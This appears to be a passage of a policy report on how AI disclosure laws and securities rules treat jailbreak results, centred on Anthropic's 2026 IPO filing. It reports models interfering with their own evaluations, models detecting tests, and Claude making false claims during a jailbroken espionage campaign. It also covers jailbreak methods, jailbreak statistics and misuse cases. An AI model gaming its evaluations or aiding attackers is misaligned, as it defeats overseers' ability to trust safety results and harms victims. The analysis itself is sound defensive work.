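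SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

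A company would take a serious legal risk if it announced that no universal jailbreak for biological weapons existed while knowing of one that worked. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor carries much less legal risk because the company's tests support the comparison. A true statement that leaves a false impression is harder to judge, such as a report that outside testers found nothing when the company's own staff had found something. OpenAI avoided that problem by disclosing both the outside testers' and its staff's results in the same card. Securities law has separate rules for what companies tell investors.

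New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments brought it closer to SB 53, barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. The ban on omissions would have helped with launch posts that mention only good news, though it is difficult to prove that a company knowingly left something out.

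The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and following it. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only that chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

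Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so regulators may learn about a jailbreak test that customers don't. The first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days of the company learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. As in California, an incident generally has to cause actual harm before it must be reported, although a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model also counts.

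The AI Act's penalty for misleading statements protects the regulator more than the public. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. This penalty does not cover a one-sided account of jailbreak testing in a launch post, which would be punishable only if it broke another law, such as the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices.

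## Jailbreaks as a risk factor in filings to investors

Securities law is stricter about one-sided disclosure than the new AI laws are. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for omitting an important fact, and buyers in a public offering don't have to prove intent to deceive. Anthropic took on that liability when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

### What a risk factor is for

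A company that offers shares in the United States files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to discuss in this filing the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky" and to explain concisely how each one affects the company or its shares. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front.

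Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and any they do list belong at the end under a separate heading. "Hackers may break into our computers" is one such generic risk. "Users may get past our model's safeguards" is more specific, but every AI developer could write the same sentence, so it doesn't help an investor choose between them.

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size in light of the company's whole activity. Whether investors need to hear about jailbreaks therefore depends on how much they would affect the company, as well as on whether they are inevitable. A near-certain jailbreak that produces a recipe for a petrol bomb is immaterial,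 but one with a 1% chance of closing the company's main product for a year might well be material.

The SEC reviews a prospectus but doesn't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### How a warning limits liability

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

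Anthropic and existing shareholders sold 980 million shares in its offering at $83 each. If the price fell to $70 because investors learned of a serious jailbreak that the prospectus should have disclosed, the loss on those shares would be about $12.7 billion. Section 11 does not cover losses above the offering price, so a buyer who paid the opening price of $111.50 and saw the shares fall to $90 would recover nothing under it. That buyer could sue under the SEC's general antifraud rule, but would have to show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

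Risk factors reduce this exposure because a company that predicted strong growth can point to its warnings if growth falls short. US law gives companies two versions of this defense. One is a statutory safe harbor, which Congress created in 1995, that protects forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts, if meaningful cautionary language accompanies them. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover Anthropic's prospectus, though it can cover forecasts in the company's later reports.

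The other defense comes from the courts and does apply to initial offerings. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a prediction isn't misleading if it comes with specific enough warnings in the same document. In a leading 1993 case, investors who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued because the prospectus had expressed confidence that the casino could pay its debts. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the prospectus also described in detail why the casino might fail. The court added that a vague, general disclaimer would ordinarily not be enough.

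Neither defense protects a company that gives investors a false impression of the past or present. In 1996 a New York federal judge compared doing so to warning a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft to the SEC on June 1, eight days before it released Fable 5. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review, 2026), it filed five confidential amendments before the public version of October 26. The company amended that version on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the changes included new AI safety text. Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration statement took effect on November 18. Section 11 applies to the text as it stood that day, so press quotations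 from October may not match the wording a court would examine.

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October IPO filing, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, in IBTimes UK, put the section at more than 70,000 words.

Anthropic's warning closest to jailbreaks is that its classifiers and monitoring "may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled", as paraphrased in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also told investors that it verifies customers differently depending on how they access the model, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

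The point about verification is the most informative of these, because an investor could then ask how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the channels with the weakest checks.

Alongside these warnings about the future, Anthropic described a real case. In September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, a few of which succeeded. In its public account of the campaign in November 2025, Anthropic said the attackers had jailbroken the model. They found a jailbreak, used it and got into real organizations, so the case is an example of the last claim in the chain from existence to harm. It predates the safeguards around Fable 5, so it provides little evidence of how well they work.

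Anthropic was also fairly specific about the limits of its testing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment. It also reported that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems evaluating them, and warned that a model able to influence its own evaluation could make safety results look better than they are.

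The filing gives the most detail about events other than jailbreaks. Four Anthropic models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. One model obtained administrator access and read an individual's personal information. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) describes these incidents as previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced three of the break-ins in July and a fourth in September. The article also reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft.

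Investors can find it hard to tell whether a filing is warning about something that might happen or reporting something that already has. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that some models had already engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail". According to IBTimes UK's article on blackmail, Anthropic was describing advanced future systems and made no such claim about Claude. If journalists can read the same filing and disagree on this point, ordinary investors probably can too.

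Anthropic's treatment of government action raises a similar problem. On October 2, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus, then still confidential, listed lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm as possible results of government actions. The story was indexed under Fable 5, Mythos 5 and export restrictions. After the public filing, *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarized a warning that future orders or laws could stop Anthropic from serving users linked to China and limit where it deploys its models. The government had already restricted access by nationality in June, and Anthropic had switched off two models in response. An investor who read only that such an order "could" affect the company would get a poor idea of how likely one is.

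### When "may" misleads

Courts have dealt with this problem mostly in data breach cases. Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, are especially relevant because Anthropic is based in San Francisco.

In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for three years. It fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that concerns over privacy and security could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October, and shareholders sued. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the suit could go ahead. It reasoned that a warning that describes risks only as future possibilities can mislead a reasonable investor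 if some of them have already materialized, and that fixing the bug did not make it immaterial, because Google's business depends on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

In the second case, Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its reputation and business. It already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet happened. In 2023 a majority of the Ninth Circuit panel disagreed. It held that Facebook had presented improper access as hypothetical when it had already occurred, which could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow. One judge dissented on this point. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the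 question, so the ruling stands.

Both decisions came early in the litigation and established only that the shareholders had a plausible case. Other courts may be more lenient. In a 2015 decision about Yum Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors concern future harm and that investors are unlikely to infer anything about the present from them. The SEC has taken the stricter view in its enforcement. In October 2024, the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical while knowing of two intrusions into its systems.

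The stricter view is more convincing when the warning is about a specific event. Someone who reads that a company's safeguards "may be circumvented" could reasonably assume that the company would mention a serious case it already knew about, but will not conclude that nobody has ever circumvented them.

How the rule applies to that sentence depends on what the developer knows when it files:

| What the developer knows | Is "our safeguards may be circumvented" misleading by itself? |
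|---|---|
| Nobody has bypassed the safeguards | No |
| Testers found narrow jailbreaks that gave attackers nothing new | Probably not, because the omitted facts are unlikely to be material |
| Testers found a universal jailbreak, since fixed | Arguably, since a repair doesn't necessarily make a failure immaterial |
| Attackers used a jailbreak to break into real organizations | Probably, if the attack was serious enough to matter to investors |
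| A universal jailbreak for a dangerous capability works today | Very likely |

No frontier developer with a public record of testing can claim to be in the first row. The second row is less safe than it looks. The Amazon finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, but the government's reaction took Anthropic's most capable public model offline for more than two weeks. Since June, a narrow jailbreak can matter to investors because of how officials respond to it, even if it doesn't help criminals.

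Anthropic is in the fourth row because of the Claude Code campaign. By describing that campaign in the filing, it told investors that attackers had already got past its safeguards. This answers the simplest version of the complaint. But disclosing one attack does not cover later ones. If a company described an attack from 2025 and left out a worse one from 2026, investors could take the older attack as typical.

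The warning that safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled" also describes something that has already happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic's staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, and the company considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But it concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist, and raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". If the prospectus gave the warning without mentioning the incident, a shareholder could argue that Anthropic had presented a known failure as only a possibility. Anthropic could reply that a gap with no known misuse wasn't material and that it had already published the facts.

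Prior publication is a reasonable defense, since it is hard to mislead investors about something they already know. It would help Anthropic most with the June order, which newspapers covered for weeks. But it is not a complete defense. The Ninth Circuit let the Facebook claim proceed even though *The Guardian* had reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, more than a year before the annual report at issue.

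Lawyers can easily comply with the rule by writing that safeguards "have been, and may in the future be, circumvented". This is accurate for any frontier developer, and it removes the suggestion that the risk is hypothetical. But it would be equally true of a company with one minor jailbreak in five years and a company with a serious one every week. The rule stops companies from implying that their safeguards have never been circumvented, but it doesn't require them to say how often this happens or how serious it was unless those details are themselves material.

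### Other developers' filings

SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, went public in June 2026. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15% of the prospectus, according to KSAT. Anthropic's took up nearly twice that share. SpaceX's risk factors also cover rockets and satellites, so the share about chatbots must be smaller still. A month after the offering, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Fable 5. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks.

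OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that OpenAI isn't expected to list before 2027. OpenAI has already written in a system card that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. A prospectus that said only that safeguards "may" fail would state the risk less strongly than the company's own technical documents, and shareholders' lawyers would presumably compare the two.

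The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong also makes companies describe their risks, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't apply there and investors cannot bring American-style class actions, so a developer listing there has less reason to write warnings as protection against lawsuits. If its warnings about jailbreaks are shorter than Anthropic's, the difference may have more to do with where it expects to be sued than with how safe its models are.

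### Candor or protection

Readers have disagreed about how Anthropic's 93 pages handle existential risk. The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) calls the prospectus unparalleled in how openly it discusses the subject. The commentator thezvi had nearly the opposite impression in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both could be right if Anthropic discussed the risk more than any other issuer has but still described it as less serious than its own researchers believe it is.

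One reason to read the list as legal protection is that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Without the statutory safe harbor, Anthropic had to rely on the courts' doctrine, which gives more protection to specific warnings, and leaving out a risk that later materializes can cost far more than disclosing it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company also faces a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that AI developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

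Fear of lawsuits can also make a company disclose less. The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out before the filing that if a company described the danger as frankly as its own staff do, every plaintiff's lawyer could cite the document as an admission. If the company understated the danger, its researchers' public statements would contradict the filing. Such a company has good reason to mention every risk, but in language too general for anyone to use against it.

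The reason the risk section grew is also unclear. Hindustan Times notes that the public version contained more risk disclosures than an earlier confidential one. Anthropic may have decided to be more open, SEC staff may have asked for more, or there may have been more incidents to report after the summer. National Law Review, which studies such changes, cautions that not every revision comes from an SEC comment.

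A better test of candor is whether a passage gives investors useful information that the company would rather not disclose. Anthropic's statements that its monitoring has gaps and that it delayed training for more than a month both pass, because customers, competitors and regulators can use them against the company. Its statement that safeguards may be circumvented fails, because everyone in the industry already concedes this. By this test, the filing is fairly candid about Anthropic's models misbehaving on their own and much less candid about jailbreaks. The Claude Code case is a substantive disclosure, but it was a year old and Anthropic had already published it.

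Even so, investors should give some weight to what Anthropic states as fact in the filing. A company faces stricter liability for a false statement in a registration statement than for the same statement in a launch post, and its directors and underwriters can be liable too. The filing is therefore better evidence of the events it describes, but a vague warning in it still doesn't show how large the risk is.

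### Harm to the company and harm to the public

Item 105 covers risks to an investment. KSAT quotes Anthropic's warning that an incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation "even if our own models do not cause such harm". The warning belongs in the prospectus because another company's failure could cost Anthropic's shareholders money.

A jailbreak can also cause serious harm without being material to investors. If a gang used a jailbroken Anthropic model to steal $50 million from a chain of hospitals, the theft would be a disaster for the hospitals. Anthropic, however, held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even if the company had to repay the entire loss, the repayment would be about 0.04%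 of that sum. The theft would become material only if it led to something larger, such as a ban, a wave of lawsuits or an exodus of customers. If nobody traced the attack to the model, it might not affect the share price.

Strong safeguards can also be a risk factor for shareholders. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus discusses the problems caused by Fable 5's data retention. Keeping the data may protect the public but drive away customers.

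The mismatch between what matters to investors and what matters to the public is greatest for the worst outcomes. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's stock and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, although it matters more to the public than anything else in the filing.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. Some investors may have bought shares for that reason and may consider harm to the public important in itself. But Item 105 applies to Anthropic as it does to any other company, and a court would still ask what mattered to a reasonable investor.

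Section 11 also compensates only shareholders. If someone used a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital and the news pushed Anthropic's shares below $83, people who had bought shares in the offering might have a claim over what the prospectus left out. The patients would have to sue under other laws, though they might be able to use the prospectus as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the danger.

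## What a disclosure does and does not establish about real-world safety

Developers mostly disclose narrow test results, such as whether testers got past a safeguard before a certain date. Such a result alone does not show whether anyone could prevent a real attack, such as one that shuts down a hospital. A conclusion about real-world safety requires several more steps, each with its own evidence.

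| Step | Evidence it needs | What developers tend to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The test resembled real attacks | Testers with the skill, time and access of real attackers, including some who hide their identity | Hours of testing or numbers of prompts |
| The safeguard still works as it did in the test | A date and version for each result, and a new test after each change | Results from before the launch |
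| A break would give attackers a real capability gain | The jailbroken model's results on realistic tasks, next to those of freely available tools | Whether the model complied |
| Attackers would use it | Cases of misuse, with an estimate of how many the developer missed | Selected case studies |
| Monitoring would catch them | How long undercover testers could work before the developer stopped them, and what they had obtained by then | Accounts of the bans it has made |

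A test that finds no jailbreaks shows resistance to attackers only if the test was realistic and the safeguard hasn't changed since. If both are true, what a jailbreak would have given attackers hardly matters. If either is false, the product may be dangerous despite a spotless test record. A known jailbreak is dangerous only if it gives attackers something new, they want to use it, and the developer doesn't stop them in time, so a product with one can still be reasonably safe.

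### What "none found" means in numbers

Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same unknown probability p of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,500 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.2%, or one success in 500 attempts. At that rate, attackers who made 5,000 attempts would expect ten successes, and the chance that every attempt failed would be about 1 in 22,000.

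The 0.2% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower. If it were one in a million, 5,000 attempts would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success. The 1,500 failures are compatible with both rates, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a jailbreak in 5,000 attempts is nearly certain or very unlikely. To show with the same confidence that 5,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, testers would need roughly 290,000 failures in a row.

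FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but one expert put together a third of them, so they were not a random sample. Larger counts have the same problem. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the classifiers that Anthropic announced in January 2026. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the chance of finding a universal jailbreak would be about 0.0015% per attempt. But a person who sends 2,000 variations on one idea has mostly tested one idea. If the attempts covered, hypothetically, only 100 different ideas, the bound would be 3% per idea.

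Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the calculation is too optimistic. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, and 1,500 random guesses will almost certainly fail to open it. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries, so the failed random guesses are no evidence that the lock would stop this thief.

Attackers can automate this kind of learning. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method in which each attempt helps improve later ones. All four work at Anthropic, and they attacked the company's own biology classifier. The finished attack got past the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier protected. An observer who counted only the early attempts in such a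 search would have had little warning of that success rate.

An outside attacker might lose their account before such a search succeeds. Zhu and colleagues measured only whether the classifier stopped each exchange, so their result does not show whether this would happen. A report of "no universal jailbreak found" would be more informative if the developer also said how many blocked requests an account can make before it loses access.

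### How tests differ from real use

Most published tests measure whether a clever prompt can defeat a model or a filter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who often used simpler methods: buying access through resellers, using stolen credentials, hiding their location or dividing a project into pieces that looked harmless. A red team that attacks from an account the developer has approved doesn't test whether the developer would notice any of these methods.

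Refusal rates can mislead because they depend on which requests are tested. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was developing malware, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards performed less consistently when the group split the work into smaller sessions. A benchmark of only openly malicious requests would have missed this weakness.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company's admission that this awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". For jailbreaks, the concern applies mainly to refusal training, since a model that detects signs of a test might refuse a request it would otherwise answer. It applies less obviously to a separate classifier that only scores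 text. A developer that reports results for the whole system should therefore say which layer blocked the requests.

Even a realistic test measures the safeguards only as they were on the day. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cyber classifier before the model returned in July and its biology classifier in August, so the launch results from June are for a combination of safeguards that is no longer in use. Safeguards can also stop working by accident, as Anthropic's biology filters did on the platforms used by contractors. Red-teaming the main product would not have revealed that gap. Finding it requires routine checks on every channel, for example sending known attacks through each one to confirm that the filters still block them.

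### What a jailbroken model can still do

Some research had suggested that jailbreaking partly limits the harm it can do, because a complicated attack can make a model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. If it were reliably high, a developer could argue that even a successful jailbreak would give attackers only poor answers.

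Zhu and colleagues tested this with 28 jailbreaks from bug bounty participants, expert red-teamers and published papers. They applied each one to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. For every combination of jailbreak, model and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for the wording that works best. They defined the relative loss as

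1 − (accuracy when jailbroken ÷ normal accuracy)

The weakest model tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest was Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
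| Biology relevant to weapons (WMDP) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Molecular cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Two thirds of the loss for Opus came from the cloning questions, and it lost only about 3.5% on the other four benchmarks. Much of the difference between the models arises because most of the jailbreaks disguise the request to get it past a filter, and a weak model often fails to work out what the user is asking.

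A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also outscored an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. An attacker who can choose between the two is therefore better off jailbreaking the stronger model than using the weaker one unobstructed, at least for questions like these. The automated attack that got past the classifiers was among those that reduced performance the least, lowering Opus 4.6's by about 2%.

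These results seriously weaken the claim that jailbroken models are much less useful to attackers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's capability when they argue that the model is safe. The advice is more credible because it comes from Anthropic staff and makes it harder for the company to argue that its models are safe. UK AISI's earlier finding on the accuracy of jailbroken models supports the same conclusion.

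Zhu and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They tested only Claude models, and the questions were harmless substitutes for the ones an attacker would ask. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, so attackers could not use those on the protected models. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

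Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked through biology research tasks as an agent, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. That average offers defenders little reassurance, because the losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% and an attacker would pick the jailbreak with the smallest loss that still got past the filters. The experiment used only 30 tasks, and the agent followed the jailbreaks' instructions inconsistently.

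Even if a jailbroken model keeps its capabilities, it may not help an attacker more than other tools would, and the difference has become harder to measure as models have improved. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) warned in July that, without new tests, policymakers and security teams would have no clear way to predict what the latest models can do. If a test is so easy that strong and weak models score alike, it also can't show what an attacker gains by jailbreaking a strong one.

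### Documented misuse and known harm

The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic described to investors is the best-documented case of attackers jailbreaking a deployed model. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

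The campaign is strong evidence that capable attackers will use a jailbreak if they have one. It is weaker evidence about how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do. The group was already well resourced, and its technical tools were mostly open-source programs that anyone can download, so the model seems to have given it speed and scale more than new skills. Claude also hindered the group by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many intrusions would have succeeded without the model.

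Ordinary criminals have used Claude too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. This figure covers only attackers Anthropic caught, and those it missed may have behaved differently.

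The biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, but it does not assert that they intended harm. In May, it had banned accounts in at least three of these cases. In two of those, the violation it cited was using Claude from an unsupported region.

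Most of the five cases were not jailbreaks. In one, the biology classifier blocked every request related to a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. In another, the safeguards kept a researcher who was planning bird flu experiments from using the stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest models, but Anthropic judges that their help was limited and mostly clerical. In the other three cases, Claude helped because most or all of the work fell outside what the classifiers were built to stop. The cases are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic chose to block than of how easily people can bypass its safeguards.

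The known harm in the September collection is mainly theft and spying. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Weapons developers in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, though the test appears to have failed. Anthropic describes no injury or pathogen release in any of the biology cases.

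Readers can't attribute all of this damage to jailbreaks. Some attackers got help that the safeguards allow, and many had skills and tools of their own. The case studies rarely show what would have happened if Claude had refused everything.

The collection includes only one case of misuse of a Fable or Mythos model, which was distillation. That could be because Fable 5's safeguards work, but it could also be because the model was new and had been available to the public for only about two of the nine months covered. Anthropic also could report only the misuse it had detected.

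### How late detection comes, and what it misses

Monitoring detected the espionage group only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It has not published how long the attackers had been active before it noticed them, which is the figure an outsider would most need.

Some cases in the September collection include a duration. One attacker used a stolen Claude credential for about three weeks, and an activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only stolen Claude credentials. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the platform that had handled the chikungunya application, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through other companies whose contracts prevent Anthropic from storing request content, so Anthropic had little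 to review.

A ban also can't recover what an attacker has already obtained. One user had Claude help build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so losing the Claude account stopped further development but didn't affect what was already built.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many similar cases it has missed, and the company may not know either, but it could estimate the number by comparing two detection methods. Suppose it finds 100 abusive accounts through automated flags and 50 through outside tips, with 25 found both ways. The flags then caught half of the accounts that the tips revealed. If they catch half of all abusive accounts, there are about 200 in total, and the company has found 125 and missed 75. Careful attackers probably avoid both methods, so the number missed would be higher.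 Even a rough estimate like this would be more useful than another case study.

The record of misuse also depends heavily on which companies look for it and publish what they find. Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude. Victims of a break-in may never learn that the attacker used AI, and nobody monitors a downloaded model running on a criminal's own computer. If there are no published cases involving another company's model, attackers may be avoiding it, or its developer may not be looking.

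### When attackers switch models

As with Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, how hard an attack is depends largely on the weakest safeguards on any model that can do the task, and a new model can make the attack easier.

Suppose the most capable model costs $20,000 to jailbreak, a slightly weaker rival costs $500, and a still weaker downloadable model costs $50. A task that all three can do costs the attacker $50. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking the first model would make an attack harder only for tasks that the other two can't do. Once a new downloadable model can do those tasks, their cost falls from $20,000 to about $50, even though the first developer's safeguards are as strong as before.

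Attackers already switch between models. The operator of the chikungunya platform changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models from other companies, and tested each new version to make sure sensitive requests didn't reach Claude. Anthropic also describes a Chinese defense researcher who built targeting software with Claude while running another model on an internal network. To the developer, a refusal followed by a switch looks like a success, because the classifier blocked the request and the user left.

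Security varies widely between companies' models, so attackers can choose a weaker one. In July, F5 Labs (2026) found that the performance of the latest flagship models clustered between about 38% and 53% on its tests, but its security scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. F5 Labs is the research arm of a company that sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing such gaps, but the pattern is consistent with FAR.AI's independent comparison.

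Downloadable models are a more lasting problem because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas a developer can repair or withdraw a model it hosts. Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. F5 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and says that the Chinese company Moonshot has since narrowed the gap with Kimi K3. The estimate covers general capability, so the delay in biology or hacking may be longer or shorter. If the estimate is about right, strong safeguards on a leading closed model keep its most dangerous skills scarce for only months.

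Distillation could shorten the delay further. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories have copied abilities from Claude without permission since February, and that the safeguards do not carry over to the resulting models. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained on Claude's answers could gain dangerous abilities even when few of them dealt with biology or hacking. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation, so an outside test of this finding would be valuable.

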